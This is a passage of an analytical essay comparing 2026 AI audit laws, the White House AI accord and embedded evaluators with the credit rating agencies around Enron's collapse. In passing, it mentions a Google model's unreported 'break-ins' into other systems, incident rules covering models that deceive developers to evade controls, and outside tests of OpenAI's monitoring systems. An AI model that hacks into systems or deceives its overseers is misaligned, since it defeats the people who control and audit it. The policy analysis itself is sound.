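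The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The fee rule prevents crude bribery, but it would have changed little in 2001, when a rating agency's usual fee already depended on the size of the bond issue, not the grade. Even under this rule, an auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, and the act doesn't require developers to change auditors.

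Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, thought enough firms could do the work. My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes him citing a "robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms, as well as the large accounting firms. The same article reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of confidential information. Legislators need such advice from people who know the systems, but Anthropic is one of the companies an auditor would examine.

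The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. This rule would probably not have forced Google to disclose its model's break-ins any sooner. An incident counts only if it involves death or injury, if a catastrophic risk materialises, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Google says its model stopped by itself and did no harm.

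### Official auditors in California

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September, neither of which requires companies to be audited. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the text of the first. Under this law, the state's Government Operations Agency must create a process by 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must publish its criteria, whereas the SEC never defined an NRSRO. It must also decide how to suspend or remove an organisation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor records.

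A press release from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the result as a voluntary and flexible framework. Earlier drafts would have given the auditors' verdicts much more legal force. In one draft, a certificate from a designated organisation would have given a developer a defence if its model injured someone or damaged property. A later draft reduced the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. In the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

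The abandoned defence would have been very close to what Frank Partnoy called a regulatory licence. Suppose a developer has a 5 percent chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit, an expected loss of $5 million, and a certificate would protect it completely. The developer would pay $2 million for the certificate even if nobody learned anything from the audit, and it would prefer the auditor most likely to grant one. The final law leaves a weaker version of this incentive, because a favourable audit may still help the developer in court.

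METR accepts free use of developers' models, which neither California law mentions. SB 813 allows payment "at reasonable market rates". *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article that Senator Jerry McNerney's office reposted, connects the law with the free access that METR used in its investigation at OpenAI. The agency will have to decide whether free access counts as payment, and what its market rate is.

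The second law creates a public register of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that from 2029 only registered auditors may check the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. The auditors' reports must describe any material gaps in their evidence or access. Under such a rule, S&P would have had to write that it had never seen a breakdown of Enron's trading profits. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

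Legislators weakened one of the independence rules before passing the law. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. This may matter more for AI than for most industries, because evaluators and developers compete for the same few specialists.

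Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplicate regulation, and accountants have more experience of audits than anyone else. But Enron's auditor also belonged to a licensed profession with independence rules.

### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

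On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

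Under the accord, each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team then checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure the problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

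Enron also had a board, outside auditors and internal controls, and Curt Launer cited their scrutiny of Andrew Fastow's partnerships to reassure his clients. Outsiders could not see what that scrutiny involved, and anyone relying on an audit under the accord will have the same difficulty unless the company publishes the findings.

According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord is not legally enforceable, though its measures could later become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

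Anthropic and OpenAI had already gone further in one respect, by promising embedded evaluators. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for such evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of AI progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

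An embedded evaluator could watch a company's systems in everyday use, which is much better than receiving a presentation like Enron's "kitchen sink" analysis. The closest example so far may be the METR and Redwood employees who spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring systems. But an outsider who spends months among the people being evaluated may grow fond of them, as Senator Robert Bennett had seen analysts do with companies. A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise.

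### What the drafters changed

Laws and contracts relied on ratings in 2001, but none of the new arrangements requires a favourable audit before a developer can release a model or a customer can buy one. If an insurer or a government department later requires one from its suppliers, an auditor's verdict could gain the kind of power an investment-grade rating had.

Under the laws and pledges in place in 2026, outside AI auditors get private access to the companies they review, as rating agencies did, and Illinois gives auditors more protection than the agencies ever had. Companies can still choose and pay their own auditors. None of the laws or pledges limits how much of its income an auditor may earn from one client, although the SEC sets such a limit for rating agencies.

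Oversight of AI auditors is stronger in California than it was for rating agencies in 2001, but the state does not require audits. Illinois requires them but does not license the auditors. Auditors there must have "demonstrated competence", and the developer that hires them is the first to judge whether they meet that standard.

Auditors' liability remains unclear. The Illinois act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, but it preserves their rights under other laws. It does not give auditors an exemption like the one Rule 436 gave rating agencies. An injured person who sued an auditor for carelessness might still lose, because the auditor's contract was with the developer. Stricter liability would not necessarily help, judging by the defensive ratings that followed the Dodd-Frank Act.

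### When one finding could stop a release

None of these texts gives an auditor the power to stop a release. The Illinois act's only outright ban, which starts in 2027, prohibits a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement listing the developer's owners, offices and contacts. The penalty for failing to file one is $1,000 a day.

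However, a developer can give an evaluator's findings consequences by promising not to release a model above some capability threshold without certain safeguards. An evaluator who finds that the model has crossed the threshold may then hold up the release. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of one such threshold, OpenAI's "Critical" level. In Illinois, a developer's framework must include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a developer that breaks its framework can be fined.

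An evaluator in that position would probably face the kind of pressure Moody's faced on 8 November 2001, when one grade could decide whether Enron kept its merger. This is an inference, because none of the texts mentions rating triggers. A developer close to the threshold would have strong reasons to dispute the tests, offer new evidence and ask for more time. Some of these objections and requests could be legitimate, as some of the new merger terms were.

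The fine would add little pressure, since a delay to the product would cost the company more. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the law to apply, takes in about $1.4 million a day.

Two differences also favour strictness in AI audits. First, Gustavo Manso's case for lenient ratings does not apply, because a favourable assessment can't make a dangerous model safe. Second, Moody's could take back a lenient verdict but not a harsh one. If anyone can download an AI model's files, a lenient verdict is irreversible, whereas a mistaken delay can end the following week.

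Graded consequences would reduce the pressure on the evaluator at any one threshold. Suppose stopping a release costs the developer $900 million. If a single finding decides whether the release stops, getting the evaluator to change it saves the developer $900 million. With graded consequences, the developer might have to add monitoring at the first level, limit the model to selected customers at the second and stop the release only at the third. If each level costs another $300 million, getting the finding moved down one level saves $300 million. But the developer then has three thresholds to dispute instead of one.

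The texts contain only parts of such a scheme. Illinois scales its fines to the severity of the violation and lets developers use several tiers of thresholds. Its auditors must also recommend improvements where they find deviations, which could work like a rating agency's watch list. California's graded sanctions, suspension and removal, apply to auditors, not models. None of the texts specifies what should happen to a model after a moderately bad finding.

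### Proposals for licensed or independently funded auditors

People who want AI audits often point to finance. According to Citizen Portal, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition said at a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405 that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". That is true of most businesses, but Enron collapsed even though its financial statements were audited.

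Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the draft, arguing that AI auditing had no objective standards for judging auditors, so a register would encourage audits of doubtful quality. The objection is sound, although her members have an interest in avoiding regulation. The final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Illinois requires "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants developed these over decades for company accounts, but nobody has yet developed equivalent standards for AI models.

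Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would decide what results they want from AI companies and license private regulators to achieve them. Each company would have to hire one of these regulators. Hadfield and Clark argued that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules, and that competition would push private regulators to invent better methods.

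Competition could also make licensed regulators lenient, since companies would choose among them. Competition from Fitch may have had this effect on Moody's and S&P. The system would then work only if the government could spot a lenient regulator and take away its licence, which requires some of the technical knowledge that governments are assumed to lack.

DLA Piper (2026) describes a similar draft bill by a Republican and a Democrat in Congress, the "Great American AI Act". The federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, though developers would still hire their auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. The Illinois act lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal law instead, if that law also requires independent audits.

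In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues looked at how other fields, including finance, health and environmental regulation, organise audits. They found that the designs varied widely and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make AI developers accountable. They were right to emphasise design, because small changes in who hires the auditor can have large effects.

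The best evidence for this comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Normally each factory there chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

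Illinois could copy the random assignment and the central fund fairly easily, since it already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the act. The rechecking would be harder to copy, because two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, while a second inspector can measure the same chimney. METR alone produced three very different estimates for Sol. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much a central fund would achieve by itself.

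*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside AI audits, argues that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts, consumer products and food. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for how thorough an audit is. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited time, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

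Such a scale would have been useful to Enron's investors. But the higher levels need much deeper access, which developers can refuse unless a law compels them to grant it. Readers could also mistake a low level of assurance for a finding that nothing is wrong, especially if a developer advertises that it passed an audit without saying which kind.
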